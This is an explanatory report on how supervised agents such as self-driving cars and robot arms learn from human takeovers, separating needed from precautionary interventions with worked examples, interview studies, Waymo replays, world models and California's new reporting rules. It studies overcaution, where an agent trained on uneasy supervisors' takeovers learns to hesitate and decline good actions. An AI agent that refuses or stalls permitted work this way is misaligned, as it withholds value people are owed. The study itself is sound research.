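# Risk-averse supervisors and the caution that agents learn from takeovers

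## What a takeover tells a learning agent, and what caution adds to it

In supervised operation, a machine acts on its own while a person watches and can take control or stop it. For example, a car drives itself through a city with a safety driver at the wheel, or a robot arm tries to fit a peg into a hole and an operator steers it back with a 3D mouse when it misses. The arrangement exists for safety, but developers also use it for training, because they learn something from each intervention about how the machine should behave. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained an arm this way on the peg task, with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it reached a 100% success rate after about 20 minutes.

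The supervisor is the person who watches, and the agent is the machine, whether a car, a robot arm or a piece of software. A takeover is the moment the supervisor takes control from the agent or stops it. Many papers call this an "intervention", and the usual word in driving is "disengagement". The correction is what the supervisor does while in control. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls a system robot-gated if a learned checker decides when to hand control to a person, and human-gated if the person decides. In human-gated systems, the person's state of mind directly sets the timing of takeovers.

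The supervisor's state of mind causes the problem. Supervisors take over when the agent is about to do badly, but also when they are uneasy or unsure what it will do next. An agent trained on takeovers of the second kind can become slow, hesitant or inactive when its task doesn't call for it. This report calls that inherited caution. Distinguishing it from good sense requires a measure of how much an action harms the agent's performance. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards, provides one.

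### Policy, reward, value and value loss

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent picks action a in situation s. For a car at a junction, s covers the positions and speeds of the other vehicles, and a is either "turn" or "wait".

The task objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve, written as a reward r(s, a): a number for each action in each situation. Value is the total reward to expect from a situation onwards:

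V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that chance might do, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent begins with action a. Value loss is then the gap between the best available action and the one the agent takes:

value loss of a = (highest Q available in s) − Q(s, a)

Take a car that wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country where people drive on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the oncoming cars have priority. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users and list this "unprotected" left turn among the situations in which drivers switch the automation off. Suppose that turning now gives a reward of +10 with probability 99%, and −200, for a collision, with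 probability 1%. Waiting for a bigger gap gives a sure +5. The example ends with this one decision, so the value of each action is just its average reward:

- Turn: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 9.9 − 2.0 = 7.9
- Wait: 1.00 × 5 = 5

Turning is the better action and has a value loss of 0. Waiting has a value loss of 2.9. (A real car that crashed on one left turn in a hundred would not stay on the road for long. The round numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

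### The threshold benchmark

Much of the field assumes that a supervisor takes over when the agent's value loss exceeds some threshold. Luo and colleagues write the assumption as a rule for a simulated supervisor:

P(takeover in s) = β if Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The threshold δ is the supervisor's tolerance, so a smaller δ means that smaller mistakes trigger a takeover. Luo and colleagues set β close to 1, for instance at 0.95, so the simulated supervisor has a one-in-twenty chance of doing the opposite of what the rule recommends. The Q in this rule is the supervisor's estimate of value, which they keep separate from the supervisor's skill, since a person may see that a robot arm is about to fail without being able to do the job any better.

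Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use nearly the same rule for a software teacher that guards a learning driver. They contrast it with a cruder rule, under which the teacher takes over whenever it would have acted differently from the learner. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slower vehicle; the learner wants to overtake and the conservative teacher wants to follow. The cruder rule prevents the car from ever overtaking, while the value rule allows it if overtaking has a high enough expected return. Xue and colleagues also prove that, under the value rule, the teacher and learner together perform worse than the teacher alone by at most an amount proportional to the threshold.

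Other versions change the shape of the trigger. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), errors add up over a window of time and the expert steps in once the sum passes a limit, though one grave error can pass it at once. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, supervisor's action) − Q(s, action expected of the agent) − c)

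Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows, and c is the effort of stepping in.

These rules agree at the junction. A supervisor who knows the values and has a threshold of 1 lets the car turn, apart from occasional errors that β allows for. On the smooth curve, a supervisor who is inclined to wait and finds stepping in effortless takes over with probability Φ(5 − 7.9) = Φ(−2.9), about 0.2%. If the car hesitates instead, its value loss of 2.9 exceeds the threshold, and the supervisor takes over to make it go. Under the benchmark, takeovers correct hesitation as readily as rashness, so an agent that learned from them would have no particular reason to become timid.

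The benchmark also shows why agents can learn from the timing of a takeover. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robotic hand has to rotate a pen. When a very poor expert made the corrections, agents scored 64 if the takeovers followed the value rule and 28 if they came at random moments, on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's level. But the trained policies got worse when Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's estimate of value less accurate. They concede that their rule may not describe real people well. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated arm and found that their takeovers tracked stalled progress far better than they tracked the value of the action at that moment.

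### Four other causes of a takeover

The benchmark compares the supervisor's score for the agent's action with the supervisor's score for their own. It works as a guide to the task only if those scores match the task's values. The two can differ because the supervisor dislikes risk, misjudges how likely harm is, is simply uncomfortable, or expects more blame for a missed takeover than for a needless one.

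Dislike of risk needs no error about the facts. Imagine a supervisor who knows the odds exactly but judges an action only by the worst 4% of cases. Out of 100 typical turns, the worst four are the one collision and three ordinary successes:

- Turn: (1 × (−200) + 3 × 10) / 4 = −170 / 4 = −42.5
- Wait: (4 × 5) / 4 = 5

This supervisor scores waiting 47.5 points above turning and takes over, although turning is better on average by 2.9.

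The score is a standard quantity from finance, conditional value at risk or CVaR; "worst-case average" is a plainer name. The finance paper *Expected Shortfall* introduces it through the question of how large the expected loss is in a chosen percentage of worst cases. For a reward R and a worst share α, the definition is

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q_u(R) du

where q_u(R) is the reward at quantile u, counting up from the worst outcome. For the turn, q_u is −200 until u reaches 0.01 and +10 after that, so the integral up to 0.04 is 0.01 × (−200) + 0.03 × 10 = −1.7, and dividing by 0.04 gives −42.5 again. Some authors work with costs instead of rewards, among them Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. Their bad cases sit at the top of the distribution and the signs flip.

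CVaR accounts for collisions because it averages the whole tail. Value at risk, an older measure, gives only the value at the tail's edge. At 4%, that value is +10 for the turn, because collisions fill only the worst 1% of the distribution, so a supervisor who relied on it would overlook them.

The share α describes a person's attitude to risk, or how much average outcome they will give up to avoid a bad one. For any α of 1% or more, the turn scores 10 − 2.1/α, which gives the plain average of 7.9 at 100% and −200 at 1%. Majumdar and Pavone describe the two ends of such a scale as risk neutrality and extreme risk aversion, and remark that a car whose only goal was to avoid every crash would stay in its garage. The turn and waiting score the same at α = 42%, so the supervisor in the example need not be unusually nervous, since anyone who averages over less than the worst 42% of cases will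 stop the car.

The score also depends on whether the supervisor applies the 4% rule to a single turn or to the total over many turns. Over a thousand independent turns of this kind, the car would collect 7,900 points on average, and even the worst 4% of totals would average more than 6,000. Waiting every time would bring in 5,000, so a supervisor who applied the rule to the thousand-turn total would want the car to turn. But people at the wheel decide about the gap in front of them, so the single-turn figure of −42.5 applies.

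A supervisor who has no dislike of risk can make the same takeover by overestimating the chance of a collision. If p is that chance, turning is worth 10 − 210p on average, which drops below 5 once p exceeds about 2.4%. A supervisor who believes p is 3% values the turn at 3.7 and stops the car. Only the 3% is wrong, so a good record of past turns could end these takeovers, but it wouldn't change what a risk-averse supervisor does if they already know the odds. Korkmaz and Bıyık include such beliefs in their model because a supervisor has to step in before seeing what the robot does and can only guess. In their example, a robot moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. People who expect it to hit the jar will step in, but they are less likely to do so if the jar is plastic.

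Discomfort is different again, because the supervisor may not expect any harm. A car that creeps into the junction or jerks its steering is unpleasant to sit in. Nordhoff and De Winter's drivers mentioned discomfort alongside low perceived safety and distrust. If sitting through the turn causes the supervisor more than 2.9 points' worth of unease, taking over is better for that person. Whether it is also better for the task depends on what the designers wrote into the reward. If they want passengers to be comfortable, the unease belongs in r(s, a) and the turn is worth less than 7.9. If the supervisor is a nervous remote operator and nobody is in the car, the unease probably does not belong there.

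Then there is blame. A safety driver who lets the car turn into a collision will have to explain it to an employer and perhaps to the police, while one who stops a harmless turn has cost everybody a few seconds. For a supervisor who cared about nothing else, taking over would pay whenever

0.01 × (blame for a missed takeover) > 0.99 × (blame for a needless one)

so whenever a missed takeover costs the supervisor more than 99 times as much as a needless one. An employer who never complains about needless takeovers makes the right-hand side zero, and then any chance of a collision is enough. This cause is easier to derive than to document. The closest things in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews are drivers' embarrassment in front of other road users and the discomfort of their passengers, which are social pressures but not quite blame.

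These causes can also act together, and one takeover rarely reveals which was at work; separating them takes further data.

### Needed and precautionary takeovers

A takeover is needed if it prevented a real value loss. It is precautionary if the supervisor made it out of unease or uncertainty and the agent's action would have lost little or no value. With the reward as written, all four of these supervisors make precautionary takeovers at the junction, and each one loses the task 2.9 points on average. If a motorcycle behind an oncoming van makes the chance of a collision 10%, turning is worth 10 − 21 = −11 and its value loss is 16, so stopping the car is a needed takeover. A log of who had control would look the same in both cases, because the car starts to turn, the supervisor brakes, and the car waits.

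About one in a hundred precautionary takeovers averts a collision. These still count as precautionary, because value is averaged over all the possible outcomes, and on average the turn was still the better choice.

A more serious objection is that the supervisor may be right and the reward wrong. The −200 is somebody's judgment of how bad a collision is. If the true figure were worse than −490, turning would be worth less than 5 even on a plain average, and the takeover would be needed. Calling a takeover precautionary therefore requires some trust in the task objective. Where designers set the penalty for harm too low, cautious supervisors may be the first to notice.

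### What training does with a takeover

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a supervisor's decision to take over marks a behaviour as one that should not continue, but does not show what the agent should do instead. The correction that follows may show this, but it is separate evidence. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes taking control, which prevents harm, from the corrective action, which gives the agent something to learn from. For the same reason, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Physical AI* labelling the periods before, during and after a takeover separately, so that training does not treat the supervisor's driving as the agent's.

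Training methods use this material in three main ways:

- Copying the correction means training the policy to choose the actions that the supervisor chose while in control.
- Penalising the takeover means giving the agent a negative reward whenever the supervisor steps in, which in Luo and colleagues' version is −1 for the action just before the takeover and 0 for every other action.
- Inferring what the supervisor values means fitting a model of when people take over, as Korkmaz and Bıyık do, and working back from it to the actions the supervisor rates highly, with the moments when the supervisor let the agent carry on counting as evidence too.

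## Sorting takeovers that were needed from takeovers made to be safe

If a developer trains an agent on a log of takeovers without sorting them first, the agent learns from the precautionary ones as well as the needed ones. The log alone is not enough to sort them, because both kinds look the same in it. They differ in what the agent would have done next, which nobody could observe because the supervisor stepped in.

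To sort takeovers that were needed from those made to be safe, developers can ask supervisors why they stepped in, estimate how much value the agent was about to lose, or rerun the event in simulation without the takeover.

### Asking the supervisor

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited 103 Tesla users through owners' forums and social media and interviewed them over Zoom, showing everyone the same questions on screen. Their analysis of disengagements uses the answers to two of those questions, one about whether and why the drivers disengage the automation and one about when it disengages itself. All the drivers had Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance for highways, and 82% also used FSD Beta, a test version of a system that also drives on city streets. The drivers are supervisors because both systems require them to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

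The researchers sorted the answers using a list of causes that Boggs and colleagues published in 2020, with headings such as perception, planning, hardware and software. They added categories for answers that didn't fit and kept every subcategory that came up at least five times. The reasons go well beyond fear of a crash. Some drivers switch the automation off because they are tired, late or simply enjoy driving. Others react to something the car does, such as braking for no visible reason or drifting into a bus lane. Drivers also take over because of snow, missing lane markings, heavy traffic, nervous passengers or impatient drivers behind them.

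Precautionary takeovers are most visible in a category called "anticipated automation failure". Drivers in this category took control before the car had carried out the manoeuvre, citing discomfort, distrust or a low feeling of safety. Nordhoff and De Winter remark that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since it isn't clear that the car would have crashed. Several drivers had the same doubt. One described the situation in the worked example, a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, and said of the car's plan that "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Another recalled a passenger saying that the car would have made the turn but that it looked scary. A driver who usually brakes for slowing traffic before the car does was "pretty sure it would stop". This looks like plain dislike of risk, because the driver expects the car to cope and brakes anyway. The driver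 who described the left turn might dislike risk or overestimate the danger, and we can't tell which from the answer.

The same drivers also step in when the car is too timid. They complain that it hesitates at four-way stops, halts before empty roundabouts and creeps through junctions when it is clearly time to go. One driver takes over when in a hurry because the car is more careful than they would be. These takeovers are needed under the reward from the worked example, because a car that waits when it should turn loses 2.9 points.

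The log may not capture both kinds of intervention equally, though. One driver said that touching the brake turns Autopilot off completely, while tapping the accelerator makes a hesitating car go and complete the left turn by itself. If the log records only full takeovers, it will show when drivers held the car back but miss many of the times they hurried it along. An agent trained on such a log would learn caution, even though its supervisor had pushed in both directions.

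The interviews include only a few remarks about blame. One driver, who turns FSD Beta off near crowds of pedestrians, saw no point "in risking someone's life or my freedom" to test it, which is at least partly a fear of the law. Another turned it off near a woman with a dog, thinking that the car probably wouldn't hit them but might turn clumsily, and that the woman would then think badly of the driver. These remarks show that worry about blame or embarrassment can cause a takeover, but not how often it does. Private owners also answer to different people than employed safety drivers do.

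These interviews have other limits as a way to sort takeovers. The category of anticipated failure merges causes that training would need to treat differently. Nordhoff and De Winter collected reasons and did not count takeovers, so nobody can calculate from their results what share was precautionary. They do cite six earlier studies in which drivers often disengaged automation in anticipation or as a precaution. Their own sample was 91% male, averaged 42 years old, and came from online communities of Tesla owners. The drivers were also recalling past trips, and one researcher did all the coding.

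The larger problem, which would remain even with a perfect sample, is that supervisors don't know what the car would have done without the takeover, though they know their own motives better than anyone else does. Questioning them can therefore help distinguish one cause of a precautionary takeover from another, but it is a much weaker way to show that the takeover was precautionary.

Asking supervisors a more specific question straight after a takeover would help identify its cause. At the junction, the supervisor could estimate how likely a collision seemed at the moment of braking. If the true figure is 1%, an answer of 3% suggests that the supervisor misjudged the risk, while an answer of 1% suggests that they braked because of dislike of risk, discomfort or concern about blame. However, people may not be able to reliably tell 1% from 3% in the second before a turn.

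### Comparing value before and after the takeover

A developer with a good estimate of value can check the agent's action directly and doesn't have to rely on the supervisor's account. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reference policy until it does the task well, and keep its value estimates, V* for situations and Q* for actions.
2. At each moment in the log, divide the Q* of the agent's action by the Q* of the best action. A ratio of 1 means no value loss.
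3. Compute recent progress, which is V* now minus V* a few steps earlier.
4. Compare the moments of takeover with all the others.

Teegavarapu and colleagues did this in the 2026 study behind Q-OIL, a training method that uses takeovers to guide an agent's exploration. Eight participants, who had all operated robots remotely before, each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. The participants watched the arm from two camera angles as it learned, and could take control with a 3D mouse.

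The ratio in step 2 was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. Progress was not. Before a takeover, the value of the situation had typically levelled off or begun to fall, and this held for every participant and every task. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for a simulated supervisor:

P(takeover at time t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps to look back and δ is the least progress that the supervisor will tolerate. They set α and β from how often people intervened and chose k and δ to fit the human data. Then they compared three simulated supervisors on data that they had held back:

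| Simulated supervisor steps in when | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| recent progress is too low | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| the agent's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| chance decides, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Precision is the share of the interventions the model predicted that matched a human one, and recall is the share of human interventions that the model predicted. Stalled progress predicts takeovers about twice as precisely as chance. But more than four in five of the predicted interventions did not happen, so most of what makes a person step in at one moment rather than another remains unexplained.

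These supervisors mostly stepped in when the arm was making no progress, which is evidence against fear as the general cause of takeovers. A fearful supervisor would be expected to often stop the arm while it was moving quickly towards its goal. An agent that learned from these takeovers would have little reason to become overly cautious.

That conclusion is uncertain. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the arm's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. They had trained the participants in an intervention protocol. If the protocol told people to step in when progress was poor, the result partly reflects that instruction.

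The near-identical ratios also have an innocent explanation. The tasks give a reward only for success, so the value of a situation with n steps remaining is roughly γⁿ, where γ is the discount. If γ is 0.99, for example, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by 1%, which gives a ratio of 0.99, and the arm can make up for a poor movement with its next one. But if the arm wastes 20 steps in a row, a good policy would have raised the value by 22% in that time. A supervisor who watched value closely would therefore step in after a run of small losses, even though no single action looked bad.

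Driving is different because some actions cannot be undone. With the motorcycle behind the van, starting the turn is worth −11 and waiting is worth 5, so that one decision accounts for the whole gap. Comparing individual actions failed for the arm, but it could work much better at the junction.

The biggest question is whether the result carries over to tasks where someone can get hurt. Nothing in the simulation could really break, so a supervisor who judges an action by its worst 4% of cases had little to fear beyond a failed attempt and some wasted time. The same person might let a robot arm fumble with a can for half a minute but stop a car from making a reasonable turn. The Tesla drivers gave both hesitation and danger as reasons for taking over, so stalled progress probably matters on the road too, along with fear. Repeating the study with a real arm and a person within its reach would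 show how much fear adds to takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues list a larger and more diverse group of real-world participants as the next step.

Their data also show that a supervisor can respond to real trouble without improving anything, which is why a developer should look at value after the takeover. The person's action had a higher Q* than the arm's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended further from success than it started. A developer who labels takeovers as needed just because the agent was in difficulty will get many of the labels wrong.

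The procedure's main weakness is that it requires the values. Teegavarapu and colleagues could train a reference policy in simulation until it mastered the task, but nobody has such a policy for city traffic. The values are especially hard to learn from experience when disasters are rare. In the worked example, turning is the better choice only while the chance of a collision is below 2.4%. If the true chance were 1%, a developer would have to observe roughly 200 similar turns, about two of them ending in a collision, to be reasonably confident that it was below 2.4%. If collisions happened once in a million turns and the break-even point shrank in proportion, the developer would need about two million turns.

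The agent's own value estimates are a poor substitute, even though every developer who uses reinforcement learning already has them, because they are least reliable where they matter most. An agent that turns into a gap it should have refused usually does so because it overestimates the value of turning. A developer who sorted takeovers by that same estimate would label the supervisor's intervention precautionary, and the agent would keep making the same mistake.

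### Replaying the event without the takeover

Simulation offers a way to find out what the agent would have done without waiting for it to happen on the road. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo, the robotaxi company, did this for its test cars in and around Phoenix, Arizona. The trained operators in those cars could take over at any time. For each disengagement, Waymo reconstructed the next few seconds as follows:

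1. Engineers start the driving software in simulation from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, and feed it the recorded sensor data. They use the software version that was in the car that day.
2. They check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, they count the event as free of contact.
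3. If the paths overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions.
4. They compare the paths again. If the two still touch, they grade the severity from the type of road user, the speed of the impact and its angle.

The third step accounts for how other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed. In simulation the car slows down, but the recorded vehicle behind it doesn't, because its driver had no need to. A simple replay would have that vehicle hit the back of the simulated car. The model instead gives the driver behind a reaction time, then lets them brake or swerve within human limits.

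Waymo's models assume that people respond when events differ from what they expected. The company calibrated them with data on real collisions and near-collisions and used separate versions for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. For the published results, each model gave one response per situation, although real people would differ in how quickly they reacted.

The cars with operators covered 6.1 million miles in 2019. Over those miles and another 65,000 driven without an operator in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other road users, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the operator's intervention, so the researchers scored them by the simulated outcome. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In the most serious, which was simulated,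 an oncoming driver turned left across the path of a Waymo car that was going straight, the reverse of the worked example. The Waymo cars had no contact, real or simulated, while turning left across oncoming traffic.

The replay ended without contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, but this doesn't show that 99.9% of takeovers were needless.

The 99.9% of disengagements without a simulated contact include much more than cautious takeovers. Schwall and colleagues count every exit from automated mode, whatever the reason, and say that only a tiny fraction had to do with safety. If 27 simulated contacts make up less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Suppose there were 30,000 and that 1% of them, 300, were for safety. The 29 simulated contacts would then be almost one in ten of the safety-related takeovers. At the junction,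 a one-in-ten chance of a collision is enough to make stopping the car a needed takeover. The 1% is invented, as Schwall and colleagues don't publish the real fraction, but the 99.9% is compatible with supervisors who were mostly right to worry.

A car can also lose value without hitting anything, for example by running a red light, blocking a lane, or forcing a cyclist to brake. The operator who kept up speed past the pedestrian prevented a small loss of time, but a replay checked only for collisions would not count that. Waymo's engineers also check for near-misses and use other measures, but the 99.9% figure doesn't include them.

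Waymo's replay also returns a single result, whereas value is an average. With the motorcycle behind the van, the chance of a collision is 10%, so nine out of ten single replays would end without one. A developer who took "no contact" to mean "precautionary" would mislabel nine out of ten needed takeovers like this one. To label them correctly, the developer would have to replay the turn many times with different reaction times and average the rewards. Schwall and colleagues mention such probabilistic outcomes as a possible improvement. They also concede that the replays can be wrong in either direction, because some simulated collisions might never have happened and some clean replays might have ended in a collision if another driver had been distracted.

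Waymo's operators are not typical supervisors. The company selects them for good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness. Their primary function, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, is to keep the car safe by disengaging, so an operator in doubt has little reason not to disengage.

These figures describe the software of 2019, and replay methods have changed since. Many researchers now use world models, which are neural networks trained on driving data to generate what the car's camera would see after a given action. A developer can give such a model a recording of the seconds before a takeover and the agent's planned path, and get back a video of the turn the agent would have made.

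Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out a flaw in this. The model receives what happened before the change of action, but not what the cameras recorded afterwards. It therefore produces a plausible future, which may not be the future of that particular street on that particular day. In their notation, H is the shared history, F⁺ is the recording of what followed, a′ is the alternative action and Y is the resulting video. Developers want the second of these distributions and usually get the first:

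p(Y | H, a′) versus p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

This biases judgments about takeovers. Suppose the motorcycle was hidden behind the van until half a second after the supervisor braked. The recording contains the motorcycle, but a world model that starts from the earlier frames has no information about it. In the generated video, the car would turn through an empty gap, and the developer would conclude that the takeover had been unnecessary.

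To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator in which they could run the same scene repeatedly. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle emerged from a side street, cut in, or braked ahead of the car. Each case had three runs: the original drive, the same scene with a different action by the car, and the different action without the event. They scored each world model's video by whether it looked more like the second run or the third. A score of 1 means the event is there as it should be, 0 means it is missing, and 0.5 means the video is equally close to both runs.

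Two publicly available world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31. Both were closer to a world in which the event had never happened. For vehicles emerging from a side street, the case most like the hidden motorcycle, they scored 0.29 and 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues then supplied the missing evidence. They estimated the distance of every point in the recorded frames, moved the points to where they would have appeared to a camera on the alternative path, and let the world model fill in the rest. The overall scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without any retraining. With Vista, each case took about 90 seconds to compute instead of 47, which is fast enough for a developer checking takeovers afterward.

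The test covered only one second after the change of action, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so none braked or swerved in response to the car. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed scripts are reasonable over one second because human drivers need about that long to react. A left turn across traffic takes longer. Zhang and colleagues also note that Waymo presented its own world model in 2026 and showed it replaying a recorded drive along a different route, but they did not test that model.

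Waymo's 2020 replay kept the recorded positions of other road users, so a motorcycle that was really there stayed in the scene, but each event got only one outcome. The newer method, a world model, can generate many outcomes but may leave out the motorcycle. Sorting takeovers by value requires both an accurate scene and many outcomes. The developer should use the recording for everything already present at the moment of the takeover, even if the supervisor couldn't see it. For what was still undecided, such as how quickly the rider would have braked, the developer has to average over many possible responses.

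A simulated task removes most of these difficulties. The developer can restore the exact state in which the supervisor stepped in and let the agent carry on a thousand times. The same is possible for a software agent if the developer kept a copy of the system the agent was working on and no outside person was involved. Where replay is this easy, it is a better way to find out whether a takeover was needed than asking the supervisor, but asking is still useful for learning why a precautionary takeover happened.

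Some takeovers can't be sorted by any method, because the replay is uncertain and the supervisor doesn't remember. It's safer to leave those unlabelled than to guess. A developer who counts a needed takeover as precautionary may train the agent to repeat a dangerous action. In most tasks where people can get hurt, that is worse than the unnecessary caution the agent would learn from the opposite mistake.

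### California stops counting disengagements

California regulators faced the same sorting problem on a larger scale. Since 2014, the state had required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a press release covering more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. On April 28, 2026, the department adopted rules that abolished the reports.

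California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets out its reasons. Companies had commented that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly in tests with a driver on board, and don't necessarily mean that the system failed. They argued that disengagements were the available measure least directly connected with safety. The department agreed, writing that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights and that the old rule had covered "precautionary or routine interventions". It wanted data on how the system performs, without what it called "conservative safety practices".

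The old rule was narrower on paper than this account suggests. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June, says the former definition covered a deactivation after a detected failure, or one where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. It excluded takeovers that safety didn't require. But to know whether safety required a takeover, a company had to know what would have happened without it, and the definition offered no method for finding out. Cautious companies could therefore count every uneasy moment and report far more takeovers than confident ones.

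Companies that test with a driver no longer report disengagements. They now report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A takeover counts only if the test driver made it in response to such a failure. For each one, the company gives the time, the place and a description of the cause. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

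The new category excludes takeovers by a supervisor who brakes out of unease while the car is working properly, as the department intended. It probably also excludes some needed takeovers. Suppose the car's sensors and computers are working, but it makes a bad decision and accepts the gap with the motorcycle behind the van. On a narrow reading, nothing has malfunctioned, so the company has nothing to report, although the test driver has just prevented an expected loss of 16 points. On a wider reading, a system that accepts such gaps isn't driving reliably. The rules list software issues and the actions of other road users among the causes, so the company could report the event, but it again gets to decide.

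Other new reports fill part of the gap. Companies must report collisions and, during testing, hard braking in autonomous mode on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The California DMV chose those limits partly so that companies wouldn't have to report harmless braking that showed the car responding well. Because the rule covers braking in autonomous mode, it doesn't seem to cover a test driver who takes over and brakes.

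For cars without a driver, companies now report immobilisations, in which a car stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. This is the closest the rules come to measuring inaction. The reports will include a car that freezes at a junction until someone moves it, but not one that lets five good gaps pass and takes the sixth, even though inherited caution would usually look like that.

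## Copying the supervisor's corrections

Copying corrections is the most direct way to learn from takeovers. It needs no reward or value estimate, and it often works well. In *Recova* (2026), a study of robot arms on tasks such as stacking rings and packing pencil boxes, training on takeovers raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. But the agent also copies the supervisor's pace and caution, because the training treats everything the supervisor does as correct.

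### HG-DAgger, step by step

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning: a person does the task, and a neural network learns to predict the person's action from the situation. Small errors then carry the agent into situations that the person never visited, where it makes larger ones. An older method called DAgger, short for "data aggregation", addresses this by letting the agent act while an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that people give poor labels when they aren't fully in control, because they rely on feeling how the car responds. Their human-gated version gives the supervisor sole control from the takeover until they hand back:

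1. Train a first policy by cloning the supervisor's own driving.
2. Let the policy drive. The supervisor takes over on judging that the car is in an unsafe situation, steers it back to a safe one and returns control.
3. Record what the supervisor did during the correction, and nothing else.
4. Add these records to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and go back to step 2.

The data from round i are

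D_i = {(o(x), π_H(x)) : g(x) = 1}

where x is a situation, o(x) is what the agent observes of it, π_H(x) is the supervisor's action, and g(x) is 1 if the supervisor considers x unsafe. Only the supervisor's judgment defines "unsafe", so their attitude to risk determines which situations enter the data.

Kelly and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The policy controlled speed as well as steering, but the main scores were collisions and road departures per metre, so a policy that had learned to drive very slowly could have scored just as well.

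HG-DAgger can also pass on caution through a safety threshold. Its policy is a group of networks, and the method records how much they disagree at each takeover. The average disagreement over the later takeovers becomes a limit, above which the trained car could hand control to a more conservative program. A supervisor who steps in while the networks still agree lowers that limit. When Kelly and colleagues cut the limit to a third of its value, their risk map marked safe parts of the road as dangerous.

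### How a few takeovers become a habit of waiting

In the example of the car at the junction, turning is worth 7.9 and waiting 5. Suppose the supervisor met 20 such gaps in their own driving, and turned at ten and waited at ten. Cloning minimises the loss −Σ log π(a | s), which for a single situation is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as it occurs in the data, so the first policy turns half the time. Over the next 100 gaps it starts 50 turns, and the uneasy supervisor stops 15 of them.

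HG-DAgger records 15 new examples of waiting. It does not record the 35 turns that the supervisor allowed, because the agent was driving. The data now contain 10 turns and 25 waits, so the retrained policy turns 29% of the time. If the supervisor keeps stopping 30% of the turns, the figure falls to 23% after the second round and 20% after the third. By then the agent declines four gaps in five, although the supervisor stopped fewer than a third of its turns, and its average reward per gap has dropped from 6.45 to about 5.6.

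An agent that copies the supervisor's corrections learns caution in two ways. Each correction is an example of waiting, so the agent learns to wait. The takeovers also interrupt turns before they can finish. About 99% of the interrupted turns would have succeeded, but the log contains no completed turn to copy and no good outcome for any other training method to learn from.

Takeovers that hurry a hesitating car would teach it to be less cautious, provided they are logged. Supervisors can also be too relaxed. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, researchers asked people supervising a simulated car's unprotected left turns to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. With these late takeovers, the car trained with HG-DAgger erred mainly through rashness. It completed the turn in 52% of trials, crashed or left its proper lane or road in 45%, and did neither in only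 about 3%.

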